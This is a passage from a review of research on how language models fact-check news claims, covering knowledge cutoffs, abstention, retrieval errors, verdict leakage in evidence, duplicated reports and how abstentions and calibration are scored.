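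Pęzik and colleagues also found that smaller models decline fewer questions about events they never learned of, which makes them more likely to invent an answer. The table shows how often models declined questions about events after their last detected drop.

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B and 27B) | 13% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) | 28% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 81% | 86% |

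The gap is large only for Gemma. Differences between model families are much bigger, and Ministral 8B declined 92% of the time. How a developer trains a model therefore seems to matter more than the model's size.

### When a model may decline

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, found that models handled true claims better than false ones, which seems to contradict the lean towards "False" in other tests. They tested GPT-4o and GLM-4, not the small open-weight models common in this field. The two models wrote 92 news stories on request, each with something wrong in it, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts or a tennis final on the wrong date. The researchers divided the stories into 1,337 claims, checked each one themselves, and asked the models whether it was accurate or false. The models could also give no verdict, and often did. That option may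 explain the apparent contradiction with other tests.

GPT-4o's results on the 697 claims from its own stories were:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 true claims | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| 532 false claims | 39% | 5% | 56% |

Most of the gap comes from the undecided claims in the last column. When GPT-4o gave a verdict, it was right on 97% of the true claims and 88% of the false ones. If it had been forced to choose and had called every undecided claim false, it would have been right on 87% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones, making false claims look easier. If it had called them all true, the figures would have been 98% and 39%. Whether true or false claims look easier therefore depends on how the model handles claims it can't decide, even if its knowledge stays the same.

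The true claims were probably easier to judge in any case. The models wrote the stories largely from memory, so many of the true details were things they had already learned, such as a tennis player's nationality. The false details included invented quotations and local events that nobody had reported.

Claims from national and international news were much easier to judge than claims from local news. Yao and colleagues counted a wrong verdict, a missing verdict, or faulty reasoning as a failure. GPT-4o failed on 39% of the claims from its own national stories and 80% of those from its local ones. They attribute the gap to training data, which probably contain far more text about an Olympic ceremony than about a rave in Watertown, Massachusetts.

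Yao and colleagues also report better results on static facts, such as which country a player comes from, than on events, though the evidence for this is weaker. When they asked GPT-4o five times with random sampling and took the majority answer, it was right on 80% of the static claims and 36% of the events. When they asked once at temperature zero, the figures were 51% and 49%. They think temperature affects the two kinds of claim differently. But a majority vote should usually agree with the model's most likely answer, and the total number of undecided claims hardly changed between the two settings, so a sorting error in one of the runs is also possible.

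### Invented evidence

A model that doesn't decline to answer may make up a source. Guo and colleagues had eleven models explain their verdicts on 2,000 Chinese claims each, and reviewers found flaws in 4,891 of the 22,000 explanations. The most common flaw was invented evidence, which appeared in 1,703 explanations. One claim, from August 2024, was that a butcher in Jilin province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. A model replied that this was not a rumour and cited a police report and confirmation from the local government, but the police had found that no such case existed.

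Factual errors in the explanations were 9% more common for claims from after the cutoff. Yet the models seldom warned readers that their knowledge might be out of date. On average, they mentioned their cutoff less than 30% of the time, although Yi-large did so more than 95% of the time.

Guo and colleagues then took claims that had led to errors and rephrased them as questions. GPT-4o invented evidence in only 14% of its new answers, and sometimes replied that it didn't know. Some of the errors might have disappeared without the new wording, as happened when Lai repeated a prompt on entertainment news. But presenting a claim as an open question is easy to try.

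### New claims about old facts

A test made only of recent fact-checks can still overstate how well a model judges recent events, because some recent fact-checks cover older events. In December 2025, fact-checkers examined a claim that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The claim is essentially true, and the event took place in Scarborough in 2022. Although the claim sounds unlikely, a model may judge it correctly because it learned of the event in training.

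*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such cases are. The researchers collected 901 claims from fact-checks published in the last three months of 2025 and had six models write a fact-check of each one from memory. They compared the evidence in the models' fact-checks with the evidence professional fact-checkers had used. Depending on the model, the evidence matched closely on all three similarity measures for 17% to 29% of the claims.

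Some matches came from combining older facts. One claim said that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. A model can work out that Trump, born in 2006, would be too young to serve, because senators must be at least 30. (Strictly, that shows only that Trump couldn't take the seat, not that there was no announcement.)

The models scored higher on the matching claims, even though all of them could now search the web:

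| Open-weight model | Matching claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 75% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58% | 53% |

The difference was too large to be due to chance for four of the six models, including Qwen, but could be due to chance for DeepSeek-V3.2. The matching is approximate, since the two measures based on meaning agreed with human judges on only 76% and 82% of a sample. Qwen's cutoff is unknown, so its training data may include reports from late 2025.

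He and colleagues call all the matching claims contaminated, using the word for more than test claims or answers that appear in the training data. If a test is meant to measure what a model remembers, knowing about the walrus is a legitimate way to get the answer right, but it becomes a problem when researchers present the score as evidence that the model can judge events it has never encountered. The *LiveFact* scores from before each event raise a similar question, since some models did better than the early headlines alone seemed to allow.

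### High scores from writing style

A program can also score well without knowing anything about the events if true and false items differ in style. The ISOT corpus, a popular collection for training fake-news detectors, combines 21,417 Reuters articles with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines why programs trained on it do so well. The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The subject labels also differ, so a program given only the label sorted the articles perfectly.

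Verma removed the labels, the Reuters tag and the duplicate articles, and F1 for detecting fake articles fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. When Verma also deleted the 1,000 most informative words, F1 was still 0.93. Words such as "said" and weekday names pointed to real news, while "video" and "getty" (from photo credits) pointed to fake news. The programs had learned to tell a news agency's house style from that of partisan websites.

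This skill mostly disappeared when Verma applied the same programs to PolitiFact statements from LIAR. Their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, and all of them were less accurate than always answering "real", which scored 56%. Length may explain some of the drop, since LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles about 415, but a program that had learned to recognise falsehood should still have done better.

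Verma trained these programs on labelled articles, whereas most tests of open-weight models only prompt them. A prompted model doesn't learn from ISOT's labels during the test. But it may have learned from its training data that reports in the style of a news agency tend to be accurate, so a high score on ISOT wouldn't show whether the model knew about the events or relied on the style.

When Verma trained the programs on older ISOT articles and tested them on newer ones, they did almost as well as before because the publishers' styles hadn't changed, so this test didn't reveal the problem. The problem was much clearer when the programs were trained and tested on different topics. DistilBERT, a small language model, then called nearly everything fake.

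### How to test for missing knowledge

To test whether missing knowledge explains a low score, researchers can compare a model's accuracy on claims about events well before its measured cutoff with its accuracy on claims about events well after it. They should sort the claims by the date of the event, not the date of the fact-check, and leave out events from the months over which the model's knowledge tapers off.

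Accuracy alone can mislead, because a model may simply become more sceptical of unfamiliar events. In this invented example, two models have the same results before the cutoff and the same accuracy after it, on equal numbers of true and false claims:

| | True claims called "True" | False claims called "True" | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, before the cutoff | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 |
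| Model A, after the cutoff | 20% | 3% | 58.5% | 1.04 |
| Model B, after the cutoff | 58.5% | 41.5% | 58.5% | 0.43 |

Model A separates true claims from false ones as well as before and has only become stricter about saying "True". Model B has lost most of its ability to tell them apart, as expected when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Researchers can also compare the AUC for the two periods if the model is open-weight.

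The later claims might also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. He and colleagues mention changes in the mix and complexity of claims over time. A second model with a later cutoff can serve as a control. If the claims became harder, both models should do worse on them. If only the model with the earlier cutoff does worse on claims about events between the two cutoffs, missing knowledge is the more likely cause.

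If a model without search can still tell true claims from false ones about events well after its training cutoff, it must be using general knowledge, older facts or the wording of the claims. To check the wording, researchers can pair each true report with a copy that changes one number to an equally plausible one, such as "57 votes to 41" instead of "53 votes to 41" for the Latvian vote. Over many such pairs, a model that never learned of the events should rank the true version higher only about half the time. If it does much better, the altered numbers probably contain a clue, or the model's training data run later than the researchers thought.

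## What changes when the model is given evidence

A more direct test for missing knowledge is to put a document that settles the claim into the prompt and ask the model again. If accuracy rises sharply, the model probably lacked the facts. If accuracy barely changes, the problem is more likely in how the model reads the document, weighs it against what it remembers, or gives its answer. Qwen3-235B showed a sharp rise on *LiveFact*, going from 52% to 80% once its prompt included headlines up to the day of the event.

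A document that states the verdict can spoil the test, because the model only has to copy it. Adding any document may also spoil it by making the model more likely to choose one label, whatever the document contains.

### From query to verdict

Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in the prompt as evidence. For the Marseille claim, a program would turn the claim into a search query, collect perhaps 40 passages, keep the handful that seem most relevant, and pass those and the claim to the model. The query may miss an article that says "port workers" instead of "dockers", or the collection may not include the article. The program may drop the one passage that gives the reopening date, or the model may misread that passage. All of these faults end in a wrong verdict, and an accuracy figure doesn't show which one caused it.

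In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed the evidence for 293 claims through each step of fact-checking, using the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. Of these, 193 came from FEVER and its sequel FEVER 2.0, which adds claims written to fool fact-checking programs. For 128 of the 193, annotators had marked the Wikipedia sentences that support or refute the claim. The other 65 were labelled "not enough information". The researchers ran the same search on two collections of about 50 passages each, built from the marked sentences, and then on all of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million passages.

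| | Tiny collections | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| **128 claims with marked evidence** | | |
| Search found all the evidence for | 128 | 111 |
| All the evidence reached the prompt for | 127 | 109 |
| Right verdicts | 101 | 101 |
| **65 claims labelled "not enough information"** | | |
| Right verdicts | 49 | 14 |

Overall accuracy fell from 78% to 60% when the model searched Wikipedia instead of the tiny collections. The whole loss came from the 65 claims without marked evidence. The tiny collections held nothing on the subject of most of these claims, and the model usually declined to give a verdict. Wikipedia has pages on those subjects, and with it the model called 48 of the 65 claims supported or refuted. Some of those verdicts may be right, since the annotators hadn't read all of Wikipedia. On the claims with marked evidence, the number of right verdicts didn't change, even though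 the search found complete evidence for 18 fewer claims. The model may have remembered some answers or found them in passages that nobody had marked.

On the 100 claims from *AVeriTeC*, accuracy fell from 65% to 36% when large collections of evidence replaced small ones. For 93 of 99 claims, the search missed at least one page that the annotators had cited, partly because the archive lacked many of those pages. The kind of evidence also changed. The small collections contained the annotators' own answers to questions about the claim, which can reveal a fact-checker's conclusion, while the large ones contained raw web pages.

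More searching didn't help. Pavlíček and colleagues also tried versions in which the model decided whether it needed more evidence, planned its questions in advance, or chose its own search tools. On the small collections, these made about two to nine times as many calls to the model as a single search did, without improving accuracy. On the large ones, no version clearly made up the loss.

### The right evidence and still the wrong verdict

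With the small collections, the system gave wrong verdicts on 56 claims even though the prompt contained all the marked evidence. In 33 of these cases, the system's final answer was "not enough information" although the label was "supported" or "refuted".

Only 15 of the 33 final answers came from the model. A separate program that checks the model's replies overruled it on the other 18. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The prompt contained the sentence that refutes this, and the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it gave its verdict as "supported". The checking program found no passage to back that verdict and replaced it with "not enough information".

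Another check was for claims about what somebody had said. The program wrongly applied it to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb of speech. On *AVeriTeC*, the checks together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. Anyone who saw only the final accuracy would attribute those losses to the model.

In the 15 cases that came from the model, it mostly required more explicit proof than the annotators did. For example, when a passage described a film as science fiction, the model did not treat the claim that the film is horror as refuted. The annotators' "refuted" label is at least debatable here, since a film can be both. In other cases the model didn't take a simple step, such as dividing one stated count by another to check a percentage.

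Larger models don't necessarily answer "not enough information" less often when a claim has a firm label. Ten models of 9 to 122 billion parameters read identical evidence, and each gave that answer on between 17 and 82 of the 215 such claims. The smallest model gave it least often. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the evidence in this comparison was complete, so some of those answers may have been reasonable.

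### When retrieved evidence does harm

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tests Llama 3.1 models with no evidence, with documents from a keyword search, and with the documents annotators marked as relevant. The table shows accuracy on *AVeriTeC* and ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about climate with scientific abstracts.

| Evidence in the prompt | AVeriTeC, 8B | AVeriTeC, 70B | ClimateCheck, 8B | ClimateCheck, 70B |
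|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 64% | 53% | 54% |
| Keyword search | 53% | 71% | 28% | 35% |
| Marked by annotators | about 69% | about 85% | about 42% | about 50% |

The last row adds the published gains to the row above. It is approximate because the researchers measured those gains against a slightly different keyword search.

On *AVeriTeC*, accuracy rose at each step, as expected if the models lacked knowledge. Across all four datasets, marked evidence beat retrieved evidence by 14 to 22 points, and the researchers conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. ClimateCheck fits that conclusion less well, because even the marked abstracts seem to have made both models less accurate than they were with no evidence. The search put only about 6% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results, and with those results accuracy fell to the level of random guessing (35%) or below.

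The wording of a post reveals a lot about its label, which may be part of the explanation. A simple program trained on the words of other ClimateCheck posts labelled 60% of the claims correctly without reading any abstracts. A model that tries to match the post to a technical abstract may lose that clue and gain little from the abstract.

A large gain in accuracy can also be misleading. On ClimateFEVER, Llama-3.1-70B scored no better than random guessing without evidence, probably because it overused some labels. Retrieved passages raised its accuracy from 24% to 44%, but the first five search results contained only 10% of the relevant passages, and the first 20 contained 28%. So few relevant passages can't have supplied much of the missing knowledge. More likely, having passages to read changed how often the model chose each label.

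### Giving the model the fact-check

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gains from evidence. The study tested 15 models on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models could choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer that they had too little information. In one condition, they received only the claim and the name of whoever made it. In another, they also received the three, six or nine most similar summaries from a set of 24,451 PolitiFact articles, each condensed to a paragraph by GPT-3.5.

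The table shows macro F1 for the five open-weight models and, for comparison, two versions of GPT-4o. The figure for guessing follows from the label counts.

| Model | Claim only | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |
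| *Guessing among the six ratings* | *0.16* | |

Without evidence, the most accurate open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 31% of the time, no more often than a program that always answers "False". The 3B Llama model rated roughly 70% of the claims "Mostly false". The test is strict because it uses six ratings, and an answer of "Mostly false" counts as entirely wrong when PolitiFact rated the claim "False".

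Models built to reason at length did little better than the standard models. Among those that improved, macro F1 rose by 0.06 on average, while one Gemini model's score fell by 0.03. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but slightly lowered the scores of two Gemini models, which hardly ever cited a page. The summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average, a large percentage partly because the starting scores were low. The summaries improved GPT-4o with web search by only 21%, but it still had the highest final score.

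There is good reason to doubt that these gains reflect improved fact-checking, because every summary ends with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, which is also the correct answer in the test. The search placed the matching summary among the first six for 98% of the claims. A program that picked out the right summary and copied its verdict would therefore score about 98%, compared with 85% for DeepSeek-V3. Web search partly has the same problem, because 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to the PolitiFact article that rated the claim.

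DeVerna and colleagues' experiment shows that most of the models tested can find the relevant fact-check among several and report its verdict. This helps when a politician repeats an old claim, but not with a claim that nobody has checked yet. The experiment required too little reasoning to establish their conclusion that models are limited mainly by their access to information and not by how they reason over it.

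Llama 3.2 3B was right only 41% of the time, even though the answer was in the prompt. Unreadable replies can't explain this, because the researchers recovered the labels from badly formatted ones. Distraction by the other summaries doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since the model did slightly better with nine summaries than with three. Missing knowledge is ruled out for nearly all of the errors, which leaves mistakes in reading the summaries or choosing a label.

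Researchers can make the test fairer by removing the verdict from the evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to delete every sentence that stated or strongly implied the verdict from fact-checking articles, leaving the rest word for word. The remaining text still reflects a fact-checker's choice of what matters, so it is easier to use than search results for a new claim would be.

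### Why a smaller program beat the open models

Fontana and colleagues gave open-weight models three tasks of increasing difficulty. The models had to say whether a fact-checking article was about a given claim, then judge a claim with its fact-checking article in the prompt, then judge a claim from memory or after one search of Google or Wikipedia. For comparison, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, on labelled claims from the same collection.

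The open models were generally better than RoBERTa at matching articles to claims, with Llama 3 70B reaching an F1 of about 0.9. RoBERTa did better on the other two tasks, even though the article in the second task contained the verdict. In that task, Llama 3 70B came close to RoBERTa on false claims, with an F1 of 0.9 against 0.95, but the gap was wider on true claims.

Scores on true claims from 2024 are low partly because only 30 of that year's 500 claims were true. As with the financial claims from Snopes, this imbalance lowers F1 for the rarer label even if the model judges each kind of claim as accurately as before. A model that judged 85% of each kind correctly would have an F1 of 0.85 for true claims in the balanced earlier years and 0.40 in 2024, while its F1 for false claims would rise from 0.85 to 0.91. The real models also had lower F1 on true claims from 2024 and higher F1 on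 false ones. The decline on recent true claims therefore does not necessarily mean that the models lacked knowledge or became more sceptical.

RoBERTa faced the same mix of labels and still did better on true claims, so the mix doesn't fully explain the results. A likely reason is that RoBERTa was trained on this collection's labels, which count "unproven" claims as false. It could also learn which topics and phrasings fact-checkers tend to rate false. In the third task it was given only the claim, so its success there can't have come from reading evidence.

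Long documents also led to many unusable replies. With a fact-checking article in the prompt, the median share of unusable replies across prompts was 39% for Llama 3 8B and 37% for Mixtral 8x7B, far above the 1% of empty results that Fontana and colleagues mention when describing their method. In the third task, the median shares were 2% and 5%. They note that smaller models in particular stop following the required format when the text is long.

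Searching helped modestly at best. The researchers limited Google to pages from before the claim, to keep the fact-check itself out of the results. They report some improvement, mostly when the model received summaries of the pages it had found, but they write in their abstract that outside information did not significantly help. The PolitiFact summaries helped much more, although the two studies used different models and labels.

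### When memory and evidence disagree

A model that reads evidence may already have an answer from its training, and the two can conflict. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, first had seven models judge claims from memory. When a model was wrong, the researchers gave it accurate evidence. When it was right, they gave it evidence that GPT-4o had falsified, for example by swapping names. These are the results for the five open-weight models, calculated from the published totals:

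| Model | Wrong answers corrected by accurate evidence | Right answers kept despite false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 31% |

A model that always followed the evidence would change 100% of its wrong answers when given accurate evidence and keep 0% of its right answers when given false evidence, while one that always ignored the evidence would change 0% and keep 100%. The two figures add up to 100 in both cases. The total is 113 for DeepSeek-V3 and just over 100 for Phi-4. It is only 65 for Llama 3 8B, which changed 34% of its wrong answers when given accurate evidence and kept 31% of its right ones when given false evidence. Larger Llama 3 models did better, and the 70B version's total was clearly above 100.

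Llama 3 8B probably doesn't prefer falsehoods. The two columns cover different claims, and the ones a model gets wrong from memory are probably harder. GPT-4o also wrote the false evidence specifically to contradict the original, while real evidence can be indirect or vague. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the generated texts may contain unnatural wording or unintended changes.

Keeping a remembered answer is right here only because the researchers knew the evidence was false. A model given a report about last week's strike should normally rely on the report over its memory. Evidence generally changed models' answers more easily when those answers had varied between runs. Accurate evidence corrected 67% of DeepSeek-V3's unstable wrong answers and 41% of its stable ones.

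Sun and colleagues took 3,995 claims about events after the models' cutoffs from Wikipedia's current events pages and kept those that the models had judged wrongly without evidence. With accurate evidence, Llama 3 8B corrected 97% of its answers and Phi-4 only 25%. But every claim in this set is true. A model that answered "true" whenever the prompt contained a news report would score 100%, so we can't tell from this result whether Llama 3 8B based its answers on what the reports said.

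### One story printed three times

A search for a news claim often returns the same agency report from several newspapers. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles closely matched an article from another outlet. They regard this as a lower bound because their sample left out many matching articles. Most of the matches they examined came from agencies, newspapers with a common owner, or licensed content.

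To see whether models treat such copies as independent confirmation, they invented people, outlets and 80 false claims. The models couldn't know anything about these people, so only the reports in the prompt could sway them. This is the share of the false claims that two open-weight models accepted:

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% |
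| The same, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% |
| Ten identical reports, ten outlets | 44% | 50% |

Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so accepting a claim here isn't a sign of poor factual knowledge. The key comparison is between one report and three copies of it, because the copies add no information about the person. The number of outlets affected both models, but repetition by a single outlet had no effect on Llama 3.2 3B. A note explaining that the reports were reprints made no significant difference to either model.

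Forced choice doesn't fully explain the effect. When Phi-4 could answer "Unsure", it did so for 68% of the claims after one report but only 4% after three copies. The drop with ten copies is harder to explain. Some of Phi-4's replies reached the length limit before giving a verdict, but the figure is still only 61% when those are excluded.

Removing the copies before the model sees them works better than a warning. In a simulated news stream made of real articles with inserted claims, Metales and colleagues showed the models only one report from each group of copies. Phi-4 then accepted 14% of the false claims spread through reworded copies, down from 67%, and Llama 3.2 3B accepted 9%, down from 62%. The models also accepted fewer true claims, by 2 points for Phi-4 and 10 for Llama. Filtering did not help when two outlets agreed on the same lie and wrote it up separately.

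### Chatbots that search the web

Most people encounter these problems in commercial chatbots, where the company controls both the model and the search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six proprietary chatbots. Over two weeks in February 2026, the chatbots answered 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reports in six languages. Their accuracy averaged 88% and ranged from 69% for GPT-4o mini to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash.

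These were questions with five options, not true-or-false claims, so guessing would score 20%. Without web search, models got 51% to 61% right on news from after their cutoffs, so some options must have been easy to rule out. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day comparison, accuracy fell by 16 to 17% on average.

Over 70% of the errors happened because the chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one. When it had the right source, it usually gave the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet in answering Hindi questions. The BBC is easy to find online, so local news may well be harder.

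The chatbots did much worse when Suzgun and colleagues added a small false detail to the question, as a user might after misremembering a story. Models that scored 88% to 96% on questions without the false detail scored between 19% and 70% on questions with it. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

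## Uncertain answers, confidence and disputed labels

A model that must answer True or False has to guess when neither its memory nor a search supplies the facts. For example, a model might have some information about 40 of 100 claims and judge 34 of those correctly, but have no information about the other 60. It will guess about 30 of those 60 correctly, for an overall accuracy of about 64%. The test counts the other 30 or so guesses as factual errors, just as it would if the model had learned 30 falsehoods.

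### Scoring an abstention

Now suppose the same model may decline, and declines exactly the 60 claims it knows nothing about. Three measures describe the result:

certainty rate = verdicts / all claims = 40 / 100 = 40%

selective accuracy = right verdicts / verdicts = 34 / 40 = 85%

abstention-friendly accuracy = (right verdicts + abstentions) / all claims = (34 + 60) / 100 = 94%

| What the model does | Certainty rate | Selective accuracy | Abstention-friendly accuracy | Accuracy if abstentions count as wrong |
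|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the 60 unknown claims | 40% | 85% | 94% | 34% |
| Guesses on the 60 | 100% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Declines all 100 | 0% | undefined | 100% | 0% |

The model's underlying knowledge is the same in every row. Abstention-friendly accuracy ranks the last row highest, even though the model there never gives a verdict and is therefore useless as a fact-checker. Counting abstentions as wrong rewards guessing instead. Selective accuracy can also mislead, because a model can raise it by answering only the easiest claims.

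A penalty for wrong verdicts removes most of these incentives. If a right verdict scores one point, an abstention scores zero and a wrong verdict loses two points, the three rows score 22, −8 and 0. With a penalty of k points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k), which is two in three for a two-point penalty.

In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) gave the closed model GPT-5.4 search tools and let it answer "uncertain" to any of 95 claims. It abstained on six and was right on 87 of the other 89. Its accuracy was 97.8% on the claims it answered, but 91.6% with abstentions counted as wrong. A simpler version with web search had to answer every claim and got 93 right. Each version made two errors, so abstaining did not reduce the total number of errors. Yang describes the abstentions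 as safety-oriented, but the claims were so easy that there were few errors to prevent.

### Decisive small models and hesitant large ones

Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Truth*, applied the three measures to nine models. Five were open-weight (Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8x7B), and four came from OpenAI. They tested the models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, dating from 2009 to 2023, that 174 fact-checking organisations had rated.

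Three of the four prompts added a question in the claim's own language: "Is this true?", "Is this false?" or "Is this true or false?" Two annotators sorted each reply into True, False or Other. "Other" covered refusals and hedges such as "likely true". The fourth prompt told the model to act as a professional fact-checker and to answer True or False only when "absolutely certain". These are the results for three models with that prompt. The last three columns are calculated from the first two, and the Llama figures are approximate.

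| Model | Certainty rate | Selective accuracy | Right, of all claims | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 88% | about 60% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 89% | 34% | 4% | 62% |
| o1-preview | 72% | 84% | 61% | 12% | 28% |

Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. They worry that small organisations will choose the cheap models, which are wrong more often and express uncertainty less often.

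The gap between 60% and 89% overstates GPT-4o's advantage on the whole set. If both models had guessed at random on every claim they declined to judge, Llama-2-7B would have scored about 59% and GPT-4o about 65%. GPT-4o would probably have done better than chance on those claims, but its selective accuracy doesn't show how much better. Differences in which claims the models answered don't explain the whole gap, however, because the larger models also did better on the claims that every model answered.

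Llama-2-7B's score of about 60% may reflect no skill. Of the 5,000 claims, 2,967 were false, so a program that always answered "False" would have scored 59%. A fair comparison uses only the 4,417 claims that the model answered. On those, the program would have scored between 54% and 67%, depending on which claims the model declined.

The certainty rate is also a poor measure of confidence. It changed a great deal with the prompt:

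| Model | "Is this true?" | "Is this false?" | "Is this true or false?" | Fact-checker prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 64% | 68% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama-2-70B | 52% | 52% | 61% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 40% | 67% | 98% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51% | 46% | 49% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 44% | 42% | 38% |

Mistral-7B gave a verdict on 98% of the claims under the one prompt that required absolute certainty. When the question was "Is this false?", it gave fewer verdicts than GPT-4o. Its knowledge was the same under both prompts, so how often it gave a verdict must partly reflect how it followed instructions and phrased its replies. Within the Llama-2 family, the larger model gave fewer verdicts, but most of the other comparisons are between models that differ in both size and developer, so they can't isolate the effect of size.

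Models chose "Other" more often for false claims than for true ones. Because 59% of the claims were false, this would happen even if the models chose "Other" at random. Qazi and colleagues suggest that conflicting information makes the models hesitate. They rule out the mix of labels as an explanation by saying that true and false claims were evenly distributed, which doesn't match their own counts.

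The region a claim came from affected large and small models differently. On two balanced sets of 1,000 claims, GPT-4o gave verdicts on 51% of claims about the Global North and 22% of those about the Global South, but its selective accuracy fell only slightly. Llama-2-7B's share of claims answered fell from 96% to 87%, and its selective accuracy fell significantly. On claims from after the models' cutoffs, small models had lower selective accuracy but higher abstention-friendly accuracy, because they declined to answer more often.

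### Have newer models learned when to decline?

Llama 2 and Mistral-7B date from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated this test with models from 2026. The closest parallel is *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, which used the Llama 3.1 models from 2024. The 8B model gave no verdict on 10% of the claims and was right on 64% of the rest. The 70B model gave no verdict on 26% and was right on only 55% of the rest. Mixtral had the lowest accuracy of all, at 53%, but its abstention-friendly accuracy was about 70%, compared with 68% for the 8B Llama, because Mixtral gave no verdict so often.

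To be useful, abstentions should be most common on the kinds of claims a model most often gets wrong. All five models in that study were less accurate on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions (43% versus 61% for Mixtral), but they didn't consistently abstain more often on those stated as facts.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) includes newer open-weight models, but it tests them on SimpleQA's short factual questions rather than on news claims. The models answered every question in the first phase and could decline to answer in the second. The last column below is a calculation that assumes they would have kept their first answers.

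| Model | Declined | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on those not declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 54% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15% | 58% | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 64% | 80% |

All four models declined to answer more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, but Gemma 4's rates were close, at 17% and 14%. Its abstentions were therefore almost random and improved its accuracy by about a point. Qwen3-235B, by far the largest of the three open models, declined least often.

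Commercial chatbots have also become more willing to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports on tests of ten chatbots on false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts that got no answer fell from 31% to 0%, while the share of replies repeating the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. If all the other replies were correct, the share of right answers also rose, from 51% to 65%, but selective accuracy fell from 74% to 65% and abstention-friendly accuracy fell from 82% to 65%. Whether the chatbots improved depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims repeated the falsehoods more than 28% of the time.

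### Confidence in probabilities and in words

A model's verdict can come with a measure of confidence, which researchers can use to decide later which answers to discard. One measure is the probability of the answer token. In the Marseille example, "True" had 60% of the probability that the model assigned to the two labels. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) first adds up the probabilities of common variants of each label, such as "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space, because each variant is a separate token.

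The other source of confidence estimates is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, for example "I am 95% sure". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts behaviour such as hedging and refusing as a third source, and warns that the three are not interchangeable. A model can have reliable token probabilities but unreliable stated confidence, or the reverse.

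Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of the claims that a calibrated model judges with 80% confidence, it gets about 80% right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts claims into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of claims in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model is 90% confident on 50 claims and gets 35 of them right (70%), and is 60% confident on another 50 and gets 30 right (60%). Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, or 10 points.

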